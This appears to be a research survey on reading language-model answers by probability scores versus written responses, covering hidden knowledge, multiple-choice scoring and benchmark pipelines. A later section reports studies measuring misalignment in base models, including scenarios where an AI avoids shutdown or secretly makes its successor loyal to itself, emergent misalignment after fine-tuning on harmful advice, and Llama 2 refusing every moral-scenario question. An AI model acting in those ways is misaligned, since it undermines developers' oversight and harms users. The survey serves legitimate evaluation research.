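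Gekhman and colleagues compared four scores. Two are the answer's probability after the question, with and without a length correction, and they measure how readily the model writes the answer. The third, P(True), is the probability of the word "True" after a prompt that asks whether the answer is correct. The fourth comes from a probe, a simple classifier trained on the numbers inside the network to separate right answers from wrong ones. They use the probe, which does not measure the model's probabilities or outputs, to detect what they call hidden knowledge, meaning information inside the model that its output probabilities do not express.

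The study covered about 1,700 questions and three instruction-trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each question, Gekhman and colleagues drew 1,000 answers at temperature 1 and had another language model mark them as right or wrong. When the correct answer from the dataset was not among the samples, they added it.

P(True) beat both versions of the answer's probability for every model and every kind of question. Judging was therefore a better measure of factual knowledge than scoring the answer directly, unlike in the grammar and plausibility tests with small models. The probe beat the best of the other scores by a relative margin of 40% on average, with 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama.

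One question is which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. The table gives Gemma's scores for each candidate answer.

| Answer | Correct | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
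| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Gemma usually writes "BMW" and then gives "BMW" a 94% probability of being true, or P(True), so checking only that answer would show no disagreement. The disagreement appears only when the candidates include "Volvo Buses", which Gemma never wrote in 1,000 samples but which ties for the highest P(True).

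For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 samples was right. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the dataset's correct answer above every wrong one, although the model had never written that answer. Some of these cases could be like the bus question, where the model wrote "Volvo" and only the longer name was missing. Gekhman and colleagues therefore also made a stricter count of questions for which the probe ranked the dataset's answer above every wrong one, no sample was correct in any wording, and the dataset's answer had a probability below 1%. These made up 7.2% of all questions. An answer that never appears in 1,000 samples very likely has a probability below about 0.3%.

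The ranking is strong evidence only if it included many wrong answers. With four wrong answers, as in the bus example, a random score would put a given correct answer first one time in five. Questions about authors or spouses can produce far more distinct wrong names, which makes a correct answer less likely to rank first by chance. The probe was trained on about 2,000 labeled questions. Its success shows that the network contains information a simple classifier can use, but not that the model uses it when writing or judging an answer.

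Choosing among samples could recover only part of this knowledge. Greedy decoding answered 21.2% of the questions correctly, and picking the sample that the probe scored highest raised this to 23.7%. Picking this way would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates. No method that chooses from the model's generated answers can recover a correct answer that the model didn't generate.

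### Generation errors and classification errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove a general link between the two roles for base models. They divide all plausible texts into valid ones and errors, and assume that the training data contain only valid texts. They then set a classification test in which half of the items come from the training distribution and half are errors drawn at random. The base model classifies a text as valid if its probability is above a threshold of 1 divided by the number of possible errors. The theorem states:

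rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid texts ÷ number of errors) − δ

The last term, δ, measures calibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model assigns to texts above the threshold and the total that the training distribution assigns to them.

The bound follows from counting both kinds of mistake. Since each half of the test has equal weight, twice the misclassification rate is the share of errors above the threshold plus the share of valid text below it. If a fraction f of all errors lies above the threshold, the model generates them with a total probability of at least f, because each has a probability greater than 1 divided by the number of errors. If the training distribution puts a share m of its probability on valid texts below the threshold, a calibrated model also puts about m of its probability below the threshold.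 Nearly all of that must belong to errors, because the valid texts there each have a tiny probability and together hold very little. Adding f and m gives the bound.

A question about a person's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so the second term is 2/364, or about half a percentage point. If a model misclassifies 40% of the test items about birthdays, at least 79.5% minus δ of the birthdays it generates will be wrong.

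Facts that follow no pattern have to be learned one at a time, so the error rate also depends on how often each appears in the training data. Kalai and colleagues show that a calibrated base model's error rate on such questions should be roughly at least the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. This lower bound includes a correction of (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples, which is about 12 percentage points for a million examples and 1.5 for a hundred million.

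The validator in this theorem applies a cutoff to the model's own probability, so it is a form of direct scoring. The theorem does not limit how well the same model can judge a statement when a prompt asks whether it is true. In the study by Gekhman and colleagues, P(True) did better than the answer's probability. Good classification also does not guarantee good generation, because the theorem gives only a lower bound on the generation error rate.

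The result also depends on the model's calibration error, δ. A model that always answers "I don't know" generates no errors but has a large δ. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ should be small in base models, because a model with a large δ could lower its training loss simply by scaling the probabilities of all texts above the threshold up or down. Later training has other objectives and can increase δ.

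Exam-style grading may give a model another reason to reject its own answer. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing is never worse than abstaining. Suppose a model estimates that its most probable answer has a 30% chance of being right. To maximize its expected score, it should give that answer. If someone then asks whether the answer is right, it should say no, since the answer is probably wrong. A consistency check would count this as a contradiction, although both responses follow from the same estimate.

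Kalai and colleagues propose including a confidence target t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.5, a wrong answer loses one point, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. An agent that followed this rule would stop giving answers that it would later reject.

### Judging code by probability and by question

Code is useful for comparing direct scoring with judgment prompts because tests can show whether a program works. In *Semantic vs. Structural Signals*, Fedrushkov, He and colleagues (2026) had models evaluate solutions to HumanEval-X programming problems. They either asked the model for an explicit quality score or used the log-probability of the code given the task, without any instruction to judge it.

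Explicit judgment worked well on model-generated solutions, particularly when the judge was a large model, and log-probability did worse. But the judges failed to tell a correct reference solution from a copy with one minimal change, while log-probability consistently favored the original.

The first result matches what Rodriguez and colleagues found for Gemma 4 on HumanEval. Correct solutions scored higher than incorrect ones 65.7% of the time by raw log-probability and 90.8% by the validator's log-odds. Generated solutions differ in length, variable names and approach, all of which affect probability without affecting correctness. A reference solution and its altered copy share nearly all of their text, so these effects mostly cancel out, as they do in a grammatical minimal pair.

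Memorization may also have improved log-probability's results on the altered copies. If a model saw the published reference solutions during training, it would score any change to them as improbable, whether or not the change broke the program. A researcher could check this with newly written problems, or by making equally small changes that leave the program correct.

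## Scores for answer options compared with written answers

Researchers can put the same multiple-choice questions to the same model in several ways and count how often the results agree.

### Three ways to read a multiple-choice answer

*Beyond Probabilities* (Lyu, Wu and Aji, 2024) compares three methods of getting a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. Letter scoring lists the options in the prompt, ends with "The correct answer is", and compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token. Option-text scoring adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each option's text. The paper lists the options in the prompt for this method too, but other researchers leave them out, so probability can be split among different wordings of the same answer. The third method lets the model write a response and then identifies which option it chose.

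The case for scores is mainly practical. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* points out that scores come out the same every time and don't require a program to find the answer in a chatty response. In *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024), a simple search for option letters identified the answer correctly in only 55% of responses, while a model trained on about 1,000 hand-labeled responses did so in 99%. A bad extraction program can therefore make scores and written answers appear to disagree more than they do.

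A letter score has a different weakness, which is that it covers only responses that begin with the letter. The probability that a written response chooses A is a sum over all the ways the response could open:

P(response chooses A) = Σ P(opening) × P(A | opening)

Suppose a model begins its response with "Sure" 90% of the time, a refusal 7% of the time, "C" 2% of the time and "A" 1% of the time. After "Sure", it answers A 70% of the time and C 20% of the time. Letter scoring picks C because C is twice as probable as A as the first token. But when the model writes a response, it answers A 64% of the time (0.01 + 0.90 × 0.70) and C 20% of the time.

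### Opening phrases and refusals in post-trained models

Wang and colleagues measured how often the first token and the written answer differ in six instruction-tuned models. These were the chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, two versions of Mistral 7B Instruct, and the larger Mixtral 8x7B Instruct. The questions came from MMLU and from OpinionQA, a collection of Pew Research Center survey questions, from which they kept 414 about public issues. They asked each question ten times with the options in different orders and used greedy decoding to generate the responses.

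On the survey questions, the two methods gave different answers in 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 and 13.3% for the largest. The table gives the results on MMLU.

| Model | Different answers | Accuracy, written | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
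| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

Comparing accuracy misses much of the disagreement. For Llama 2 7B, the two methods gave different answers to more than half of the questions, but their accuracy differed by only 6.1 points. In the remaining disagreements, either both answers were wrong or one method's correct answer was offset by the other's correct answer to a different question.

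Wang and colleagues name refusals and conversational openings such as "Sure" as two causes of the mismatch. Llama 2 7B refused just over half of the survey questions, either by choosing the listed option "Refused" or by declining to answer. Shibani Santurkar and others had earlier reported few refusals on the same questions. First-token scores could also select "Refused", but they often selected an opinion instead. A considerable part of the mismatch remained when Wang and colleagues excluded refusals.

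Llama 2 7B also refused every question in the MMLU subject "moral scenarios", so its written accuracy there was zero, although answers could still be read from its first-token scores. The zero correctly measures what a user would receive, but it is weak evidence of whether the model could tell which option was correct.

### Stricter prompts

Telling the model to answer with a letter does not eliminate the mismatch. All the MMLU figures above come from a prompt that already asked for only a single letter. On the survey questions, Wang and colleagues compared that instruction with a looser one to select an option and a stricter one to start the answer with a single letter. The mismatch fell as the instructions became stricter for every model except Mistral 7B v0.2, but it did not disappear.

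Showing models an example of the format, with three placeholder options and the answer "C", made the mismatch higher than under the strictest instruction for five of the six models. Llama 2 70B's first-token answer was "C" about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% under the strictest instruction. The options were in a different order each time, so a strong preference for one letter can't reflect an opinion. The written answers were spread more evenly over the letters.

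Part of the mismatch may come from reading the scores at the wrong token. In a follow-up paper, *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) observe that Llama 2 always begins with a space token and that Google's Gemma 7B usually repeats the word "Answer:" first. They therefore also read the scores at the second token for Llama 2 and the third for Gemma. The scores became slightly more stable but were still less stable than the written answers.

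The size of the mismatch also depends heavily on the setup. For Llama 2 7B chat, Lyu and colleagues found that letter scores and written answers disagreed on 18.6% of MMLU questions, instead of 51.4%. For Mistral 7B Instruct they found a mismatch of 60.8%, while Wang and colleagues found 10% to 15%. Lyu and colleagues' prompt ends with "The correct answer is", which makes the model unlikely to begin with "Sure". This may explain the Llama result, but it doesn't explain the Mistral one. Because the mismatch rate depends on the prompt and extraction method as well as the model, a rate from one study may not hold in another.

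Scoring the full text of each answer option leaves out every response that opens with something else, just as scoring the option letters does, because the text and the letter would begin at the same position. The first-token mismatch is therefore not a reason to score full texts instead, although *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026), which tests what models can report about the hardware precision they run at, cites it as one. Wang and colleagues tested only first tokens, but they wrote that their results cast doubt on other probability-based methods too.

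### Which method gives steadier answers

*Look at the Text* examines whether written answers change less than first-token answers when a question changes in ways that shouldn't matter. It tests instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and 13B, and Mistral 7B v0.2 on MMLU. The changes are typos, swapped letters, swapped words, shuffled options and three extra options ("No correct answer", "Refuse" and "I don't know"). For most of these changes, the paper measures the entropy of the answers over repeated runs, where lower entropy means more consistent answers.

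Shuffling the options had the largest effect. For Llama 2 7B, the entropy was 1.04 bits with first-token answers and 0.68 with written ones, compared with 0.87 and 0.56 for Gemma and 0.52 for both with Mistral. Adding the three options changed the first-token answer on up to nearly 70% of questions for the Llama 2 and Gemma models, and changed the written answer much less often. For Mistral, the rate was about 25.5% with both methods. Mistral usually starts with the letter as asked, so the two methods mostly give the same answer.

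Written answers were also more accurate than first-token scores for Gemma, at 50.8% against 30.2%. In Gemma and Llama 2 7B, written answers depended less on option position than first-token scores did, even after a method called PriDe corrected the scores for position bias. This matters for researchers who hope to correct the scores instead of reading the text.

Llama 2 7B's written answers to the moral scenarios questions showed no position bias, but this was because the model refused all 895 questions.

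In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about which method is noisier. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 100 MMLU questions from each of 18 subjects, each after a line such as "You are a migrant" or "You are a human". In one version, the model wrote its answer at a temperature of 0.1. In the other, the researchers inserted each of the four letters as the answer, averaged the log-likelihood over the text and chose the letter with the highest average. The four texts differ only in the letter, so this amounts to letter scoring.

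Changing the persona affected accuracy less for scores than for written answers, with average standard deviations of 0.013 and 0.020. The overall results were nearly identical. With the persona "human", the accuracies in the paper average 59.5% for written answers and 60.2% for scores, although on high school mathematics written answers were seven points lower (29% against 36%).

*Look at the Text* tracked the answer to each question, while Sorokovikova and colleagues tracked accuracy over 100 questions, where changes from right to wrong can cancel changes from wrong to right. Sorokovikova and colleagues also generated the written answers with some random sampling, which greedy decoding would have removed. The two methods gave Llama 3.1 very similar accuracy, so it may resemble Mistral, for which *Look at the Text* also found little difference in steadiness.

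### Base models

The case for scoring is stronger for base models, which follow instructions poorly. Lyu and colleagues tested five base models and five post-trained models with no solved examples in the prompt. The table gives the share of MMLU questions on which each score agreed with the written answer.

| Model | Letter score, base | Letter score, post-trained | Option text, base | Option text, post-trained |
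|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 69.3% | 81.4% | 26.5% | 53.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 59.1% | 76.2% | 49.5% | 67.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 76.4% | 84.5% | 62.6% | 71.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 43.5% | 39.2% | 64.9% | 56.1% |

Agreement was usually lower for the base model, except with Mistral. For LLaMA 1 7B, an older base model, agreement was 25.2% with letter scores and 23.9% with option text, about the 25% expected from random guessing on four-option questions.

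Lyu and colleagues treat the written answer as the standard because it is what users see. That makes sense for a chat model, but a base model's written answer may be the one at fault, since the model may not be answering the question at all. The base version of Mistral 7B scored 59.7% on MMLU by option text, 52.8% by written answer and 38.5% by letter. Because option text was more accurate than the written answer, a disagreement between the two is not good evidence against the option-text score.

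They also gave four models one to five solved examples on Belebele, a reading test in many languages, and found that the scores then agreed less with the written answers. But the written answers came from prompts without examples. Evaluators usually give base models examples for both methods, so this result doesn't show how far the methods would differ in ordinary use.

### Scores as a cheap substitute for written benchmarks

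Generating written solutions is slow, so developers would like to track a model's progress during training with scores instead. Hangya, Küch and Gold (2025) tested this in *From Understanding to Generation* on eight open base models with roughly one to seven billion parameters, each at several stages of training. They converted four benchmarks that normally require written answers for scoring: GSM8K (school mathematics), TriviaQA (factual questions), SQuAD (reading comprehension) and HumanEval (programming).

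In one version, the model scored the correct answer against wrong ones without seeing the options in the prompt. In the other, the researchers recorded only the log-probability of the correct answer. The table shows how strongly each version correlated with the written results. "Over training" is the correlation across stages of a model's training, averaged over models. "Between models" is the rank correlation of the models' average results.

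| Benchmark | Against wrong answers, over training | Against wrong answers, between models | Correct answer alone, over training | Correct answer alone, between models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| TriviaQA | 0.87 | 0.90 | −0.58 | −0.90 |
| SQuAD | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| HumanEval | 0.86 | 0.70 | −0.19 | −0.43 |

Comparing the correct answer with wrong ones worked fairly well, and it cut the average time for HumanEval from 115 minutes to under one. Scoring only the correct answer failed on TriviaQA, where the log-probability fell as the models got better at writing the answer. Hangya and colleagues do not establish the cause, but this could in principle happen if wrong answers lose more probability than the correct one. For example, if the correct answer's probability falls from 0.04 to 0.03 while the strongest wrong answer's falls from 0.05 to 0.01,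 greedy decoding starts to get the question right despite the correct answer's lower score.

The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Most abilities improve during training, so two measures can rise together without measuring the same thing. MMLU, which has different questions, correlated with the written TriviaQA results almost as well as the converted TriviaQA did (0.85 over training). For the comparison between models, the paper describes ranking eight, but its p-values, such as 0.04 for a correlation of 0.90, fit a ranking of only five.

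### When the methods rank models alike

A researcher who only wants to know which model is better may not mind if two methods disagree on individual questions. The published accuracies of Lyu and colleagues allow a check. Ranking their ten models by each method gives these rank correlations with the ranking by written answers:

| Benchmark | Letter score | Option text |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.77 | 0.96 |
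| TruthfulQA | 0.82 | −0.05 |
| Belebele | 0.99 | 0.95 |

On MMLU, scores for the option text gave nearly the same ranking as written answers. For the Llama 2 models, however, they matched the written answers on fewer individual questions than letter scores did, so similar rankings do not imply close agreement on questions.

Scoring the option text did not rank models usefully on TruthfulQA, a set of questions chosen because they tend to draw out common misconceptions. All ten models scored between 24.7% and 34.6% this way, while the accuracy of their written answers ranged from 12.6% to 60.5%. One likely reason is that false sayings are often familiar phrases. When the question was whether you can teach an old dog new tricks, the proverb that you can't scored highest by option text, while the answer that you can scored highest by letter.

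The ten models also differed widely in ability, which makes their ranking easier to reproduce than a ranking of closely matched models. Pant, Newpane and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali*, trained three small base models to answer instructions in Nepali written in Latin letters. Llama 3.2 3B gave the reference answers a higher probability than Qwen2.5 3B did in all three training runs, by 0.042 bits per byte. The answers the two models wrote were about equally close to the references, with overlap scores of 30.5 and 30.6. Gemma 2 2B came last on every measure, so the weakest model was the same by probability and by written answers, but only probability separated the other two.

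Recent post-trained models can swap places entirely. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, reports the following on the multiple-choice RedSage-Bench.

| Model | Scored by log-probability | Written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 86.6% | 45.7% |
| Qwen3.6 | 59.2% | 85.9% |

Gemma 4 leads Qwen3.6 by 27 points when answer options are scored and trails it by 40 when the models write their answers. Writing gives a model room to work toward an answer, which may have helped Qwen3.6, and the program that extracts the answers may have missed correct ones from Gemma 4. The accuracies don't show whether either happened. On another test in the audit, where the evaluator reads only the last line of the response, changing the prompt style moved a model's test score by up to 40 points, with a median of 7 across ten models.

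*Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026) found that the scores of an open model with one billion parameters picked out the correct scientific hypothesis from sixteen more often than a much larger proprietary model did when told to rank them. The comparison changed both the model and the method of getting its answer, so it doesn't show the effect of the method alone.

### Models that reason before answering

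Many current models write a long stretch of reasoning before they answer, so a first-token score doesn't measure the answer. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025), which aims to detect boilerplate replies early, works around this by inserting an empty reasoning section and then reading the first token of the response. It applies this method to an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and to Microsoft's Phi-4 Reasoning Plus. The resulting score is usable, but it is for a model that has skipped its reasoning.

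Hangya and colleagues compared the log-probability that models gave to correct GSM8K solutions with the models' performance on written answers over the course of training. The correlation was 0.81 when the scored solutions included the steps, but 0.13 when they contained only the final number.

Another option is to interrupt the reasoning. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) forces an answer after each step, records the most probable option, and finds the last point where that option changes. An early score matches the final answer only if the option doesn't change later. As its title indicates, the paper argues that models settle on an answer early, which would make early scores more useful than they first appear.

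A score taken early in a solution can still be a poor guide to whether the final answer will be right. *Rethinking Reasoning with MDLMs* (2025) stopped Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct every five tokens as they solved GSM8K problems, added the words "The answer is", and measured the log-probability of the correct answer. For most of the solution, this score predicted whether the final answer would be correct much less well than a comparable score from a diffusion language model, which fills in text in stages rather than from left to right. The test included only solutions of up to 128 tokens, which covered 53% of the problems for Llama and 44% for Qwen, so the result may not apply to longer reasoning.

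Reading the letter after the reasoning avoids these problems but introduces another. The probability of an answer is now an average over all the reasoning the model might have written:

P(A) = Σ P(reasoning) × P(A | reasoning)

Suppose a model's reasoning leads to A seven times in ten and to B three times in ten. After any one run, the letter the reasoning argued for will have a probability close to one. A researcher who reads the scores from a single run will therefore conclude that the model is almost certain of its answer, which will be B three times in ten. This is a particular concern for studies such as *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which compares the probabilities of option letters with the distribution of people's answers to the same question. To estimate the model's own distribution, a researcher has to sample the reasoning many times and average the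 results.

Many commercial models can be tested only on their written answers because their log-probabilities aren't available. *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning based on fables, couldn't get log-probabilities for Claude 3.5, Gemini Flash 2.0 or the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, and for OpenAI's GPT-4o it could get them only for the 20 most probable tokens. The 2026 cybersecurity audit left GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 out of its comparison because it couldn't get their log-probabilities.

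## Scored and sampled dispositions in base models

On an exam, a researcher can use the answer key to check which readout gives more right answers. There is no answer key for how readily a base model writes an AI that resists shutdown, or for which view of animal farming it favors. When two readouts disagree on such questions, accuracy can't show which one to trust, so the researcher has to work out what each one measured.

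### Misalignment rates from lettered options

Tice and colleagues tested whether text about AI in the training data changes what a base model predicts an AI assistant will do. They had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 scenarios based on articles, podcast transcripts and textbooks about AI safety. Each scenario offers an aligned action and a misaligned one that would serve many goals, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. In one scenario, an AI designs its successor and can give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own. The prompt lists the actions as (A) and (B) and ends with "Answer: (", so that a letter should come next. The misalignment rate is how often the model picks the letter of the misaligned action.

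| Training text of the base model | Scenarios from articles | Scenarios from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7% | 39.6% |
| Web text without most discussion of AI | 30.9% | 21.7% |
| Ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents on misaligned AIs | 50.8% | 40.1% |
| Ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents on aligned AIs | 9.2% | 5.9% |

The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the article scenarios and none of the textbook ones. The low rate in the last row of the textbook column therefore shows that the effect extends to new scenarios. Both columns come from lettered options, so the rate doesn't show that the effect extends to other ways of measuring it. The main results after post-training also come from two-option questions. Tice and colleagues call these questions simplistic and write that their numbers reflect propensities rather than execution.

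These results don't show whether the models would also write fewer texts in which an AI misbehaves. There is some reason to expect they would, because the synthetic documents describe AIs making such choices in prose, and a continued story resembles that prose more than a lettered question does. But we can't infer from the letter scores how much the models' writing would change, if at all.

The models were also unusually well prepared for this readout, because Tice and colleagues included about a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions in the last stage of base training to teach them the format. A base model without that training may handle lettered options less reliably.

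### Option order

Base models can respond very differently to small changes in a prompt, so Tice and colleagues averaged each result over eight versions. They used four wordings, which differed in details such as where the instruction to answer with a letter appeared, and showed each with the options in both orders. To measure order bias, they calculated how often a model picked the first option across the two orders. A model that chose by content alone would do so half the time. Some wordings produced a strong bias, but with most wordings models picked the first option between 40% and 60% of the time. The model trained on ordinary web text had the largest bias.

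Averaging over both orders keeps the bias from favoring either action, but it pulls the result toward 50%. If a model answers a fraction b of the questions by position and picks the misaligned action at rate m on the rest, then:

measured rate = b × 50% + (1 − b) × m

A measured rate of 45% could come from a model that answers 80% of the questions by position and picks the misaligned action 25% of the time on the rest, or from one that answers 20% by position and picks it 44% of the time on the rest. The 44.7% for ordinary web text is therefore hard to interpret, and it is close to the 50% that a model would score if it ignored the content entirely. The 9.2% is much clearer, because even if every misaligned choice came from position, the model would have answered only 18.4% of the questions that way.

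The share of first options can also hide order bias. Suppose a model picks the first option in both orders on half of the questions and the second option in both orders on the other half. Its share of first options is 50%, although none of its choices depended on the content. A better check is to count the questions on which the model picks the same action in both orders.

Tice and colleagues interpret some middling scores as a sign that the model lacks knowledge. On a personality test with four lettered options, a model trained on text with most discussion of AI removed scored higher on harmful traits than one trained on ordinary text. They suggest that it knew little about how an AI system should behave, which moved its answers closer to random guessing. A base model can therefore appear more misaligned because it doesn't understand the question.

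### One scored pair and many written responses

Tice and colleagues also report that their method did not prevent emergent misalignment, the broad harmfulness that can follow training on narrow harmful material. Haseeb and Tahir fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations, and measured emergent misalignment with both scores and written responses. The paper calls the starting model "Base", but it already has instruction training, so the results are only indirect evidence about base models.

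The scoring test uses prompts with one aligned and one misaligned response each. The preference score S is the difference between their average log-probabilities per token, and ΔS is the change due to fine-tuning:

S = mean log P per token (misaligned response) − mean log P per token (aligned response)

ΔS = S(fine-tuned model) − S(original model)

In the generation test, the models wrote responses at temperature 1, and a judge model rated each one for alignment and coherence. A response counted as misaligned if its alignment score was below 30 and its coherence score was at least 70.

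| Measure | Medical | Finance | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean ΔS, 50 response pairs used to develop the method | 0.448 | 0.470 | 0.412 |
| Mean ΔS, 10 further pairs | 0.290 | 0.296 | 0.290 |
| Misaligned responses, 168 other prompts | 26.8% | 34.5% | 27.3% |
| Mean S, nine test prompts | −0.009 | 0.013 | −0.022 |
| Misaligned responses, the same nine prompts | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |

Scoring and sampling give the same broad result. Fine-tuning raised the relative score of the misaligned response on nearly every pair, and all three models often wrote misaligned responses. The finance model also ranks first in every row. But the scores poorly predict how often the models write misaligned responses. On the ten further pairs, the three ΔS values differ by at most 0.006, while the finance model wrote misaligned responses about seven percentage points more often than the others.

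The nine test prompts give the most direct comparison, because both readouts used the same prompts. The preference scores there are close to zero, but this doesn't show that misaligned responses are about as likely as aligned ones, even though 39% to 51% of the written responses were misaligned. If both responses had 200 tokens, a score of −0.009 per token would make the aligned text about six times as probable as the misaligned one. At that length, a ΔS of 0.29 would mean that fine-tuning had raised the odds of the misaligned text against the aligned one by a factor of about 10²⁵. Neither number measures the probability of all the other misaligned and aligned responses the model could write. Both prepared responses also came from the medical model, which Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge may bias the comparison.

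The generation rates depend on whether incoherent responses are counted. The medical model wrote 144 responses to the nine prompts, of which 109 were coherent and 56 were misaligned. That is 39% of all responses but 51% of the coherent ones. The corresponding rates are 51% and 62% for the finance model and 42% and 53% for the sports model. This choice could matter more for base models, which often give off-task responses.

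The two readouts agreed better about changes within a model. Haseeb and Tahir replaced the output of selected attention heads, which are small components of the network, with the output of the same heads in the original model. Replacing five heads in each model lowered the rate of misaligned responses by 16.0 points for the medical model, 30.6 for sports and 38.2 for finance. Replacing the three heads that all the models had in common lowered S by 0.057, 0.100 and 0.120, in the same order. This is encouraging for researchers who use scores to track an intervention's effect, but the evidence comes from only three models, and the two tests replaced different sets of heads.

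### Win rate and mean preference score

Brazilek and Dunn (2026), in *Assert, don't describe*, scored two base models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, on 50 questions about the treatment of animals. Each question has two prepared answers. One supports animal welfare, and the other acknowledges the concern but reaches a different conclusion, for instance by accepting the trade-off or deferring to current practice. The answers share about 94% of their vocabulary about animal welfare and differ in length by 1.26 tokens on average. This keeps familiarity with the topic's words from deciding the result, but some effects of wording can remain because the two answers express different messages. Brazilek and Dunn used base models because instruction training could have influenced the models' stance, and because a model doesn't need to follow instructions for a researcher to score prepared answers.

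Two measures summarize the scores. The win rate is the share of questions on which the pro-welfare answer has the higher log-probability per token. The mean preference score is the average gap between the two answers' log-probabilities per token. Both models had a win rate of 48 out of 50, but the mean preference score was +0.774 for Llama and +0.594 for Mistral. The models have different tokenizers, so the difference between these means doesn't show that Llama's preference is stronger.

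The win rate was already 96% and had little room to rise, so Brazilek and Dunn relied mainly on the mean preference score. The two measures can move in opposite directions, as an invented example with four questions shows.

| Question | Gap before training | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.0 | +0.3 |
| 2 | +0.6 | +0.3 |
| 3 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| 4 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Win rate | 50% | 100% |
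| Mean preference score | +0.6 | +0.2 |

The win rate doubles because two narrow losses become narrow wins, but the mean falls by two thirds because the large gap on the first question shrinks. Training therefore appears to strengthen the preference if a paper reports only the win rate, and to weaken it if the paper reports only the mean. Reporting the gap for every question avoids this problem.

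The measured effect of fine-tuning also depends on the comparison. Brazilek and Dunn fine-tuned each model on 100 short passages with a particular feature, such as moral vocabulary, and separately on 100 matching passages without it. For seven of the ten features, Llama's mean preference score was higher after training on the passages with the feature than after training on the matching passages. But only three of the seven raised the score above the +0.774 Llama had before fine-tuning: moral vocabulary (+0.891), evaluative language (+0.863) and descriptions of severe harm (+0.829). Most of the fine-tuned versions of Llama scored below the original model, so the training mostly weakened a preference the model already had, and some features limited the loss.

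Brazilek and Dunn want to know how models frame everyday answers about subjects such as recipes, pets and hunting. Two prepared answers to a direct question about animal welfare are only an indirect test of that. A more direct test would be to sample the models' answers to recipe questions and count how many mention the animals.

### How much probability the scored options cover

When a researcher compares only a few options, the result depends on how much of the model's probability those options hold. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, measured this share for 120 base models and their post-trained versions. They also tested how well the models predicted 10,050 decisions that people made in games of bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated cooperation. The study covers predictions about people rather than the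 models' own conduct, but it uses the same kind of readout.

Each prompt ended partway through a line of JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data, at the point where the decision belongs. Shapira and colleagues then took the probabilities of the possible decision words and rescaled them:

predicted chance of accepting = P("accept") / [ P("accept") + P("reject") ]

With this ending, the decision words held about 90% of the probability. They held less than 10% when the prompt ended with "Answer: " or an even barer ending. Rescaling hides this difference, because probabilities of 0.60 and 0.30 give a 67% chance of accepting, and so do 0.02 and 0.01. In the second case, the other 97% of the probability is on other words and could easily reverse the result, as in surface form competition.

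The share of probability that a model puts on the decision words also depends on the task. The post-trained version of Gemma 3 27B put nearly all its probability on these words in the bargaining game and almost none in the persuasion game, while the base version put over 90% on them in both. Checking one prompt on one task therefore doesn't establish that a readout works for a model.

Shapira and colleagues excluded a pair of models from a game if either one put less than 80% of its probability on the decision words. This removed 146 of the 480 comparisons. Base models predicted people better in 79% of all 480 comparisons and in 85% of those that remained. A second filter, which removed pairs where both models predicted poorly, raised the figure to 91%.

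The study also separates the effect of post-training from that of the prompt format. The base models won by 9.7 to 1 when they read plain text and the post-trained models read their usual chat format. The ratio fell to 5.0 to 1 when both read plain text, and to 5.3 to 1 when both read the chat format. Comparing each model only in its usual format therefore overstates the effect of post-training.

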